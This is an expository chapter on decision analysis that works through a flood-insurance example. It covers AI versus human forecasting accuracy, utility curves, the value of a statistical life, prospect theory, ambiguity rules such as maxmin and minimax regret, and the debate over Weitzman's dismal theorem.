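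However, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand*, found that long-term flood probabilities and pictures of the risk on ladders and grids, alone or combined, did not significantly change average demand for insurance. Demand generally rose among younger homeowners and those more worried about climate change, and fell among older homeowners and those less worried. Such messages may still be useful, but an adviser can't assume that they will make a particular client more cautious. The homeowner should see the 22% figure whether or not it persuades her to buy insurance, because it covers the time she might stay in the house.

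### Forecasts from AI systems

AI systems now forecast many ordinary events about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that lead means giving what actually happened a probability about 0.3% higher, in relative terms. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

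Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team made it worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. An analyst who combines forecasts should choose the forecasters carefully, because a large crowd can include many poor ones.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion, but it is less clear what it measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Some questions also came with the current price from a prediction market, where traders bet on the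 outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price after allowing for the number of comparisons. A system could therefore score well on those questions by staying close to the market price.

There is no market price or long run of similar questions for the homeowner's flood. Even a large test reveals little about the accuracy of very small probabilities. Suppose a system gives 1,000 unrelated disasters a 1 in 1,000 chance each, and none of them happens. This would happen 37% of the time if the system were right, and still 14% of the time if the true chances were twice as high. The system's overall score would depend mostly on common events.

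The dangerous cases may also differ in kind from the common ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes test settings designed to produce this problem. A rare, high-risk type of task was usually missing from the data used to make a forecast but appeared once the system was in use, so the forecast was too low. Real data can have the same gap. The forecasting model *EVEREST* (2026) was well calibrated across nine tasks, but its developers say that the extreme scarcity of the largest events, such as the strongest class of solar flare, limits both fitting and testing it.

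AI can still help with the parts of a fault tree where its forecasts can be checked against many outcomes. The homeowner's engineer could compare an AI system's forecasts of heavy rain and river height with what happens each week, then use the reliable ones in the tree. He would have no such record for the chance that both valves jam in an extreme flood, so he should give the homeowner a range for that branch and check whether the total stays on the same side of 1 in 80 across the whole range.

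## Putting values on losses and choosing how much risk to accept

The 1 in 80 threshold for buying flood insurance holds only if every dollar matters equally to the homeowner. If the dollars that keep her out of hardship matter more, an analyst has to find out how much more.

### Measuring what money is worth to one person

The usual method is to ask about gambles. The analyst keeps the earlier scale, on which wealth of $300,000 scores 1 and wealth of $100,000 scores 0. He asks the homeowner to imagine an even chance of ending up with either amount, and to name the sure amount that would be just as good. Her answer is her certainty equivalent. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so that amount must also score 0.5. If she says $173,000, she is risk averse, because she values the gamble at less than its average outcome of $200,000. The analyst then asks about an even chance of $173,000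 or $300,000 to find the amount that scores 0.75, and continues until he can draw a curve.

People's answers about risk depend on how an analyst asks. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, describe an earlier experiment in which people seemed to like risk when they named a selling price for a gamble, and to dislike it when they named a buying price. The analyst should therefore ask in more than one way, show the decision maker any conflict, and let her decide which answer to keep. Small errors may not matter much, since Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, note that many decisions stay the same despite errors in estimating what people want.

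Her answer of $173,000 fits logarithmic utility, in which a person's utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth. Equal percentage changes then matter equally: the step from $100,000 to $173,000 is a rise of about 73%, and so is the step from $173,000 to $300,000. The most she should pay for a year's cover, *P*, makes insuring exactly as good as declining:

ln(300,000 − *P*) = 0.99 × ln(300,000) + 0.01 × ln(100,000)

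The solution is 300,000 − *P* = 300,000 × (1/3)^0.01, or about $296,722. She should pay up to about $3,278, so the policy is worth buying at $2,500. It now becomes worthwhile at a chance of about 1 in 131, down from 1 in 80. She should therefore buy it at either of the fault tree's totals, 1 in 100 or roughly 1 in 130, though the lower one only just justifies it.

The answer depends heavily on how much she would have left. In every row below, the flood costs $200,000 and the expected loss is $2,000.

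| Wealth without a flood | Wealth after an uninsured flood | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $2,229 |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | $3,278 |
| $220,000 | $20,000 | $5,213 |
| $201,000 | $1,000 | $10,382 |

With logarithmic utility, each halving of wealth lowers utility by the same amount. A flood that costs her $200,000 and takes her from $300,000 to $100,000 is equivalent to about one and a half halvings. If the same loss takes her from $220,000 to $20,000, it is equivalent to about three and a half, so avoiding it is worth much more to her.

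The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so if the flood would take everything, the formula implies that the homeowner should give up almost all she owns to avoid even a tiny chance of it. Nobody should do that, because a ruined person can still earn a living, borrow from relatives or go bankrupt. If she expects to save another $700,000 from future earnings and counts it as wealth, the top row applies, and by the formula she should pay no more than $2,229 and decline the policy. But she can't use those earnings to rebuild next month unless a bank will lend against them. The analyst should ask what she could draw on after a flood before choosing a curve.

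### Combining several aims

A flood could also keep the homeowner out of her house for a year. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard way to combine such aims. The analyst scores each aim separately, from 0 for the worst outcome under consideration to 1 for the best. If *u*₁ is her score for wealth and *u*₂ is her score for time at home, the simplest formula adds them with weights:

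*U* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂

To find *k*₁, the analyst asks her to compare two options. One gives her the best wealth and the longest time away from home for certain. The other is a gamble that gives either the best of both or the worst of both. *k*₁ is the chance of the best result at which she is indifferent between the two options. He finds *k*₂ in the same way.

Adding the scores is legitimate only if she doesn't mind how good and bad outcomes fall together. Two coin tosses can test this. In one, she gets the best of both or the worst of both. In the other, she always gets the best of one and the worst of the other. Each toss gives each aim an even chance of going well, so she should be indifferent if the simple formula fits her. She may prefer the second toss because she couldn't bear to lose her savings and her home together. Keeney and Raiffa then add a term, provided that her attitude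 to gambles on one aim doesn't depend on the level of the other:

*U* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*u*₁*u*₂

If *k*₁ is 0.7 and *k*₂ is 0.5, the first toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second has one of 0.6.

The weight given to each aim makes sense only for a stated range of outcomes, and it must change if the range does. Asking people how important each aim is in general is a common mistake. Most would call a home more important than money, but that doesn't show whether avoiding one week in a hotel is worth $50,000.

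### Pricing a small risk of death

Some floods also drown people. In a 1980 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard imagines offering someone money to take a black pill that has a known probability of killing them painlessly. His example is a 25-year-old man who spends $20,000 a year. Howard works out the man's price from his answers about how he would trade years of life against spending and how much risk he would accept in his standard of living.

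The man would want $243 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. For small risks, his price rises in proportion to the chance, as if he valued his life at $2.43 million. Howard calls a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort, so this man's price is $2.43 per micromort. His price rises faster than the chance once the risk is above about 1 in 100, and he wouldn't accept a risk above about 1 in 10 for any sum.

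A white pill removes a risk that he already faces. His wealth limits what he can pay, and he would give at most $363,000 even to escape certain death. A person can therefore consistently refuse any price for his life and still have a limit on what he can spend to save it. For small risks, the buying and selling prices are practically the same.

The man can use his price per micromort for everyday decisions. American accident figures for 1966 imply about 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles, so he should pay at most about $656 a year to remove that danger. But the price is suitable only for risks up to roughly 1,000 micromorts. A patient with a 1 in 10 chance of dying in surgery faces 100,000, so she needs to think about the gamble directly.

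Governments use a similar figure, the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a risk of 10 micromorts, and each would pay $24.30 to remove it. One of them would be expected to die, and together they would pay $2.43 million to prevent that death. An older method valued a life by the person's earnings. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* objects that this treats people as property of the state or assumes that policy should simply maximise national product. The earnings method can also give a far lower figure. An income stream that would cover all the spending of the young man in Howard's example costs $363,000, about a seventh of the value he places on his life when the risk is small.

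The figure is a price for small changes in risk, so the common objection that a life has no price doesn't apply to it. The man who accepts $243 for one such change would still refuse any sum to play Russian roulette. Every safety budget is limited, so refusing to name a figure doesn't avoid the trade-off between money and safety. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 lifesaving programmes and found that they spent very different amounts per life saved. Changing the value placed on a life within a broad range usually didn't change which policies the analysis favoured. Agencies could therefore improve their spending without agreeing on an exact figure.

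Differences in wealth are a harder problem. In Howard's model, the value doubles if the man's spending and his tolerance for risk both double. A government that used each person's own value would spend more to protect the rich than the poor. If it used one value for everyone, poorer people might have to pay, through taxes or prices, for more safety than they would choose.

People may also dread some deaths more than others. *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a British government paper, describes a way to measure this without asking about money. Researchers ask people what change in the risk of dying from one cause they would consider as good as a given change in the risk from another.

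Howard thought that only the person at risk, or someone she has chosen to act for her, could ethically use her price. A company that wants to build a dam above the homeowner's house can't justify a large risk to her by showing that she accepts similar risks on the road.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is a descriptive theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is often what they have now and sometimes what they expected to have. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. The effect of each extra dollar also fades as a gain or loss grows. The typical values from the 1992 paper give:

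- value of a gain of *x* dollars = *x*^0.88
- value of a loss of *x* dollars = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

People then multiply these values by decision weights instead of probabilities. The weights are too high for small chances and too low for large ones. For losses, the 1992 formula is:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, and a 90% chance gets about 77%.

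The theory predicts that the homeowner would pay up to about $5,110 for cover, more than twice her expected loss, because she gives too much weight to the small chance of a flood. If she weighted that chance correctly, she would pay at most about $1,070, since each extra dollar of loss hurts her less than the one before. Loss aversion doesn't affect either amount, because the premium and the flood damage are both losses and the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 cancels out.

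If the chance of the flood were 90%, her expected loss would be $180,000, but she would pay only about $150,000 to avoid it. The theory therefore predicts that people will insure against unlikely disasters and gamble when a large loss is likely. This might lead a firm close to bankruptcy to take a desperate risk. Logarithmic utility would instead make the firm's owner more cautious, because she has so little money left.

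The prediction about unlikely losses fits only some people. Many participants in the insurance experiments by McClelland's group bid nothing. Kahneman and Tversky had allowed for this in 1979, when they wrote that people may either overweight a very small chance or ignore it. Allowing for both makes the theory more realistic, but it also means the theory can't predict which a particular homeowner will do.

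In experiments, whether people gamble to avoid losses depends partly on whether the money is real. When Laury and Holt used imaginary payoffs, more than half of the people who avoided risk with gains sought it with losses. With cash, the most common pattern was to avoid risk with both gains and losses, though people were closer to neutral about losses. Raising the payoffs fifteenfold made it even rarer for people to switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses.

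### When the stakes are real and large

Holt and Laury measured how caution changes with the stakes. Participants made ten choices between a safe option, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher payoff rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would pick the safe option in the first four choices and the risky one in the rest. Other rounds multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90.

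| Payoffs | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, imaginary money |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 |

With the original payoffs in cash, the average was a little over 5. When the payoffs were 90 times as large, the risky option paid $346.50 or $9, and six of the 18 participants chose it only when there was no chance of getting $9. Increasing the payoffs had almost no effect when they were imaginary.

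Everyone who faced large real payoffs had first made choices with small payoffs, so practice might have caused some of the change. In a follow-up published in 2005, Holt and Laury gave 168 students only one list each. Making the payoffs 20 times larger raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 when the payoffs were real, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when they were imaginary. Analysts almost always ask clients about imaginary gambles, so a homeowner who names $173,000 in an office may be more cautious when her own money is at stake.

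Poorer people are sometimes less cautious than wealthier ones. In *Do the Wealthy Risk More Money?*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2005) found that many people sought risk with small sums and avoided it with large ones. But when the sums were larger, risk seeking was more common among the less wealthy participants than among the wealthy, the opposite of what one would expect from logarithmic utility.

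Television game shows offer much larger stakes. In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant owns one of 26 closed briefcases, each containing a prize. In the Dutch version, the prizes range from €0.01 to €5 million. The contestant opens other cases to learn which prizes she hasn't won, and after each round she can sell her own case to a "banker" for a guaranteed sum. In their paper *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States.

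Most contestants were moderately risk averse, but they tended to take more risk after doing badly or well in the game. A Dutch contestant named Frank opened the case containing his last large prize, and his average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He later refused a guaranteed €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. In the Dutch games, contestants with ordinary luck accepted 31% of offers, compared with 14% for those who had done badly and 25% for those who had done well.

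Prospect theory can explain this if the reference point moves slowly. Frank still thought of himself as having a chance at a fortune, so €6,000 felt like a loss. A version of the theory with this feature correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76% for expected utility. But it had more adjustable parameters, and Post and colleagues acknowledged that an unusual utility function that changed with earlier results might do as well. They also cited an analysis of the British show that found no loss aversion.

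The study also complicates Holt and Laury's result. In a classroom version of the game, raising the average prize from about €40 to €400 didn't change how soon students stopped. Television contestants with the risk aversion that Holt and Laury estimated would generally have accepted the banker's first offer, but no contestant did. People may judge a sum by comparing it with the other sums in view, so neither experiment gives a figure that an analyst can safely apply to a decision about a house.

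### Rabin's argument about small gambles

The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that expected utility cannot explain why people avoid small risks. Suppose someone would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If she maximises expected utility of wealth, the next $110 she gains must be worth less to her than the last $100 she has. A dollar at the top of that $210 range is then worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at the bottom.

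Since she would refuse at any level of wealth, the same drop must happen over the next $210, and the next. After $2,100, an extra dollar is worth less than 40% as much to her, and after $21,000, less than a ten-thousandth as much. Because large winnings soon become almost worthless to her, Rabin showed, she would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. By contrast, the homeowner with logarithmic utility and $300,000 would accept an even chance of losing $100 or winning just $100.04.

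Rabin thought loss aversion was the better explanation. Someone who feels a $100 loss twice as strongly as a $100 gain will refuse the small gamble without being absurdly cautious about large ones.

Critics question whether people would refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth. *Rejecting Small Gambles Under Expected Utility* concludes that refusing small gambles is consistent with expected utility at realistic degrees of risk aversion, and that the paradox appears only at unrealistic ones. Others apply utility to the winnings from a gamble instead of to total wealth. Holt and Laury did this and fitted one curve to payoffs from a few dollars to several hundred. But utility then depends on changes from a starting point, which is much of what prospect theory proposed. Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments can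 be made against many alternatives to expected utility.

An adviser should therefore ask about gambles as large as the decision. If he worked out the homeowner's utility from her dislike of a $100 bet, he could recommend insurance at almost any price. If she wants to follow expected utility, she should worry much less about small losses and, for example, decline an expensive warranty on a kettle.

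### Whether feelings should count

Kunreuther and colleagues describe an experiment in which people put a value on new airport safety equipment. One group learned that it would save 150 lives. Other groups learned that it would save a percentage of those lives, from 85% to 98%. Each group saw only one version. People valued every percentage above 90% more highly than saving all 150, although 98% of 150 is only 147. A 98% success rate sounds excellent, but people have nothing to compare 150 lives with.

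This is an error by almost any standard. The pleasant feeling came from how the choice was described, and nobody who saw both versions would want to pay more to save three fewer people.

Other feelings are consequences of the choice. If the homeowner declines insurance, she may lie awake whenever it rains, and those sleepless nights are as real a loss as the premium. Kunreuther and colleagues wanted a normative theory that takes feelings into account. They thought the case for ignoring feelings was strong for repeated decisions, such as buying shares, but weaker for one-time decisions, such as a critical medical choice.

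An adviser who counts feelings can use them to justify any choice. A salesman could frighten the homeowner and then sell her something to relieve the fear. She can guard against this by asking whether she would still have the feeling after comparing the options side by side and understanding the probability, and whether the choice would change it. Insurance would ease her worry about money but wouldn't protect her from a flood, so fear of drowning is a reason to buy an alarm instead.

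A feeling that passes these tests can go into the calculation, but only once. Suppose the homeowner counts her future earnings, so cover is worth $2,229 to her, and she would pay another $300 a year to stop worrying about the cost of a flood. The total of $2,529 is just enough to justify the policy. She must be sure that the $300 is for the worry itself, because her utility function already includes how bad losing the money would be.

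Regret could count in the same way, as it did for Ms Jones, but people may overestimate its influence on their choices. *Risk Attitude in Real Decision Problems* analysed 298 episodes of the Italian version of *Deal or No Deal* and found that adding regret to expected utility didn't significantly improve its account of contestants' decisions, although adding probability weights did.

An official deciding for other people can't settle the matter by examining her own feelings. In *When lives are in your hands*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Slovic ask what she should do if the public is misinformed, rejects the axioms of decision analysis, or may not really want what it asks for. They argue that she should sometimes overrule the public's wishes, but in some of these conflicts they could not say whether the official or the public should prevail.

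## Choosing when the probabilities are uncertain or the loss cannot be undone

Each calculation so far has used a single figure for the chance of a flood. People facing high-stakes choices seldom have such a figure, so Kunreuther and colleagues asked for better tools for handling uncertain probabilities. They doubted that standard theory could settle every such choice. Sometimes people don't even know what the possible outcomes are. Hardly anyone had imagined the attacks of September 11, 2001, although terrorists had attacked the World Trade Center in 1993.

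The homeowner knows her outcomes but not their probability. Suppose her engineer will say only that the yearly chance of a flood is somewhere between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50. The analyst can compare that range with the break-even chance, at which buying and declining are equally good. With her logarithmic utility and a $2,500 premium, this is the figure found earlier:

*p* = ln(300,000 / 297,500) / ln(300,000 / 100,000) ≈ 0.76%, or 1 in 131

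A break-even figure like this is often enough to decide. If the engineer's whole range lay above 1 in 131, she could buy without knowing anything more. But the figure falls inside his range, so she needs a rule for choosing when she can't settle on a probability.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, questioned whether people always act as if they assigned probabilities to uncertain events. He described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 for drawing it. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but whichever it is, they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black can't both be more likely in that urn than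 in the other.

Another of his examples uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

| Bet | Chance of winning $100 |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer red to black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. They also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely. Together, these preferences violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some event, that payment shouldn't affect the choice between them. Yellow pays the same on both bets in each pair, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

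Ellsberg mostly put these questions to colleagues, with imaginary money, though he cites a nearly identical experiment with similar results. More surprisingly, many people kept their answers after he showed them the conflict with the axioms, including Savage, at least when Ellsberg last asked him. Raiffa also tended to break the axioms, but felt guilty and went back to his analysis.

Ellsberg called what bothers people about the unknown urn "ambiguity". It is high when information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, as when three engineers give the homeowner three different figures. But some people's preference for known odds may come partly from a dislike of odds that they have to work out in stages. Chew (2023) found signs of a shared component in people's attitudes to ambiguity and to compound risks, where one lottery with known odds determines the odds of another. That dislike would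 be a weaker reason for an adviser to defer to them than a concern about poor information.

### Averaging over the range

An adviser who accepts Savage's axioms will ask the homeowner how much weight she gives to each possible probability. If the weights are *w*ᵢ and the probabilities are *p*ᵢ, she should act on the average:

*p̄* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

If she thinks 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 are equally likely to be right, she should act as if the chance were their average, 1.1%, and buy. The spread around that average doesn't affect a single year's choice, because expected utility is linear in the probability.

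The best argument for this approach is that it uses everything she believes and keeps her choices consistent. Its weakness is that she may have no basis for the weights. Sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with different inputs, shows how much the decision depends on them. She should buy if she thinks there is more than about a 31% chance that 1 in 50 is the correct flood risk. She may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above 31% than to estimate the flood risk itself. If she has no idea, she will know which judgment her decision depends on but still not know whether to buy.

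### Planning for the worst probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, propose a rule for someone with too little information to choose one probability. She keeps the whole set, *C*, of probabilities that she considers possible. She works out each option's expected utility under every one of them, and judges the option by the lowest result:

value of an option = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of its expected utility under *P*

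This fits the common answers to Ellsberg's questions. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on black could have no chance. A bet on "black or yellow" is certain to have a 2/3 chance, while a bet on "red or yellow" could have only a 1/3 chance.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses in this way. One axiom allows for hedging. A person who can't tell whether red or black is more likely in the unknown urn can toss a coin to decide which to bet on, and her chance of winning is then one half whatever the proportions of red and black. The axiom requires only that such a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. Under Savage's theory the mixture is exactly as good as either option, so she has no reason to toss the coin.

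Buying insurance leaves the homeowner with $297,500 whatever the probability. Declining is worst if the probability is 1 in 50, when it is as good as having $293,480 for certain. She should therefore buy, and would pay up to $6,520 for the insurance. The trouble is that only the highest probability in the range affects how much she would pay. If one careless expert persuaded her to extend the range to 1 in 10, she would pay up to about $31,200, however strong the evidence for lower probabilities.

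*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects this rule with sensitivity analysis. It treats a choice as objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and as subjectively rational if its worst expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's. Neither buying nor declining is objectively rational here. The homeowner could defend buying as subjectively rational, but a neighbour who declined wouldn't have made a demonstrable mistake.

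### Minimising regret

Under minimax regret, a person compares each option with the best she could have done. An option's regret in a given situation is the utility of the best option there minus its own. She then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

choose *a* to minimise the maximum, over situations *s*, of [best utility in *s* − utility of *a* in *s*]

If the true chance is 1 in 500, buying insurance has a regret of 6.2 thousandths of a unit of utility. If it is 1 in 50, declining has a regret of 13.6 thousandths. She should buy, because buying has the smaller maximum regret. With only two options, the rule leads to the same choice as taking the midpoint of the range, 1.1%, as the probability.

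| Rule | Most she should pay for a year's cover |
|---|---|
| Expected utility at 1 in 500 | $658 |
| Expected utility at 1 in 100 | $3,278 |
| Expected utility at 1.1% | $3,604 |
| Minimax regret | $3,604 |
| Maxmin expected utility | $6,520 |

This rule counts the cost of needless caution as well as the cost of a disaster, which is its main attraction. But an option that she rejects can change her choice between the others. Suppose a neighbour offers her $3,000 now if she stays uninsured and agrees to pay him $50,000 in a flood. The regrets, in thousandths of a unit, become:

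| Option | If the chance is 1 in 500 | If the chance is 1 in 50 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | 14.8 | 0 | 14.8 |
| Decline | 8.7 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Accept the neighbour's offer | 0 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

She should now turn down both the neighbour's offer and the insurance she was about to buy. It's hard to see why an offer she doesn't want should change her decision about the insurance.

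### Robust decision making and precaution

Robust decision making is a way of testing plans against many possible futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable result, simulates each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, and looks for what the failures have in common. A simple score for a plan is:

robustness = number of futures in which the plan meets the minimum / number of futures tested

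Suppose the homeowner's minimum is $150,000. Declining the policy fails in every future with a severe flood. Buying it mostly succeeds, but the simulation might show that it fails when water comes up the drain and the policy excludes that damage. She could then pay for wider cover or replace the valves. This search for weak points is the best reason to use the method, because it can improve the options as well as rank them. The score is less trustworthy because it depends on which futures the analyst includes. Counting those futures equally also treats them as equally likely, which can bring back the assumption that the method was meant to avoid.

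The precautionary rule is simpler still. In one version, if an option could lead to ruin and an affordable alternative could not, a person should choose the alternative, even without good evidence about the probability. This keeps her from dismissing a danger just because nobody has measured it. The rule also favours insurance here, but it doesn't specify the most she should pay. Precautions can be dangerous too. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks whether such a principle, taken too literally, would stop all progress, and how the extreme risks of a warming climate compare with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power.

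For the homeowner, these rules mostly imply that $2,500 is worth paying. When they lead to different answers, the adviser should show her which assumption causes the difference instead of picking the rule that gives the answer he prefers.

### Paying to learn more

She might also reduce the uncertainty. Suppose she gives equal weight to probabilities of 1 in 500 and 1 in 50, and a survey could reveal which is right. Without the survey, she would buy insurance. With it, she would still buy if the probability were 1 in 50 but decline if it were 1 in 500, so the survey benefits her only in the second case. Comparing her expected utility with and without the survey shows that she should pay up to about $920 for it if she will use the result for only one year, and more if she will use it for longer.

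Real surveys are sometimes wrong. If this one is right 80% of the time, a reassuring result still leaves a 20% chance that the true figure is 1 in 50. The average chance of a flood is then 0.56%, low enough for her to decline insurance, and the survey is worth about $330. If it is right only 65% of the time, a reassuring result leaves the average at 0.83%. That result would change her estimate of the risk, but she would buy insurance whatever the surveyor reported, so the survey is worth nothing to her.

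### Waiting before an irreversible step

Some information arrives only with time, and anyone who takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to use it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

Suppose a town above the homeowner's house could drain a marsh for farmland worth $1 million. There is an even chance that the marsh prevents $1.6 million of flood damage, and otherwise it prevents none. A study will settle the question in a year, but waiting would cost $100,000 in lost crops.

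| Plan | If the marsh prevents floods | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drain | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Drain now | −$600,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Wait, then decide | $0 | $900,000 | $450,000 |

An official who compared only draining now with never draining would drain the marsh, but waiting a year for the study is better than draining now by $250,000 on average. If the town waited a year and then drained the marsh without learning anything, its average gain would be $100,000, so the study adds $350,000 to the value of waiting. Economists call that $350,000 the quasi-option value.

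The case for waiting depends on irreversibility. It doesn't require a dislike of risk, because the town in this example cares only about averages. If the town could restore the marsh for free after a year, it should drain now, collect $100,000 in crops, and restore the marsh if the study showed that it prevented floods. That plan averages $550,000 (leaving aside a flood in the first year). Arrow and Fisher concluded that when an activity is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent.

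Waiting can also cause losses that can't be undone. Weitzman points out that greenhouse gases build up while governments wait for better evidence, but also that governments can't recover the money they spend on replacing fossil fuels if some of it turns out to have been wasted. Someone who risks irreversible losses by either acting or waiting should look for a temporary measure. The homeowner could insure for one year while she waits for the survey, then decide whether to spend $60,000 on raising the house.

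### When the worst cases dominate

Weitzman mainly argues that ambiguity about catastrophes can overwhelm an expected-utility calculation. He considers how much people today should give up to provide one more guaranteed unit of consumption about two centuries from now, when climate change may have made everyone poorer.

Economists have only limited data from which to estimate the spread of future growth, but they often assume that growth follows a bell curve whose spread they know. Accounting for the uncertainty in the estimate makes extreme results more likely. For example, if the spread is known, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations below the middle is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the spread is estimated from five observations, the chance of a result at least five estimated standard deviations below the middle is about 1 in 490. More data would lower this chance, but extreme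 results would always remain more likely than under the bell curve. Statisticians call this a fat tail.

An extra unit of consumption is also worth more to people who have very little. As future outcomes get worse, the value of that unit rises faster than the probability of those outcomes falls. If *y* is the logarithm of consumption, the probability shrinks like a power of *y*, while the value grows exponentially. The expected value of the extra unit is therefore infinite, a result Weitzman calls the dismal theorem. He says such cases may not need a separate theory of ambiguity aversion, because people who maximize ordinary expected utility already dread an unknown spread of outcomes.

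Nobody should pay an infinite price, so Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption can't fall. The amount people should pay then depends on the floor. He derives it from a value for avoiding the end of civilisation, analogous to the value of a statistical life, but no data can show what that value should be. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, on the scale used for small risks, his formula implies that people should give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of it. If the multiple is 100, roughly the usual figure for one person's life, they should give up about 33%.

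Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. Utility must also fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, as logarithmic utility does. Under that assumption about utility, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could wipe out all consumption, however small the chance that it will hit, which Nordhaus finds unrealistic. He adds that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their probability would not affect what governments should do.

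Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds some of the replies more convincing than others. Some critics had observed that an infinite value for the first extra unit shows only that people should set aside some consumption, not all of it. Millner answers that this assumes people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. If even a costly climate policy leaves some chance of catastrophe, the problem can return. He also finds the attacks on fat tails unconvincing. But he accepts the objection to unlimited utility, and shows that a different utility function gives finite answers that may depend little on the tail.

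That repairs the mathematics but still leaves a value judgment about how bad a catastrophe would be for society as a whole. Asking individuals may not settle it, because Millner shows that even if each person's utility has a limit, the total for society may not, since a few extremely cautious people can dominate it. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. The most defensible of those ideas is that an analyst shouldn't leave out the worst outcomes just because their probabilities are vague. She should include worse and worse cases until the recommendation stops changing, and say so if it never does. The homeowner's analyst can stop quickly because the homeowner can lose at most $200,000.

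### A rival to expected utility

In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (Buchak, 2012), the philosopher Lara Buchak raises a different objection to expected utility, that it doesn't let people care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst outcome. Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017), she describes three parts to a rational decision: utilities, probabilities and an attitude to risk. Prospect theory also changes the weight of probabilities, but it describes what people do, while Buchak proposes a standard for what they may rationally do.

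To apply it, a person ranks the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. She starts with the worst, then adds each improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

Here *p*₂ is the chance of getting *u*₂ or better, and so on. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives less weight to improvements that she may not get.

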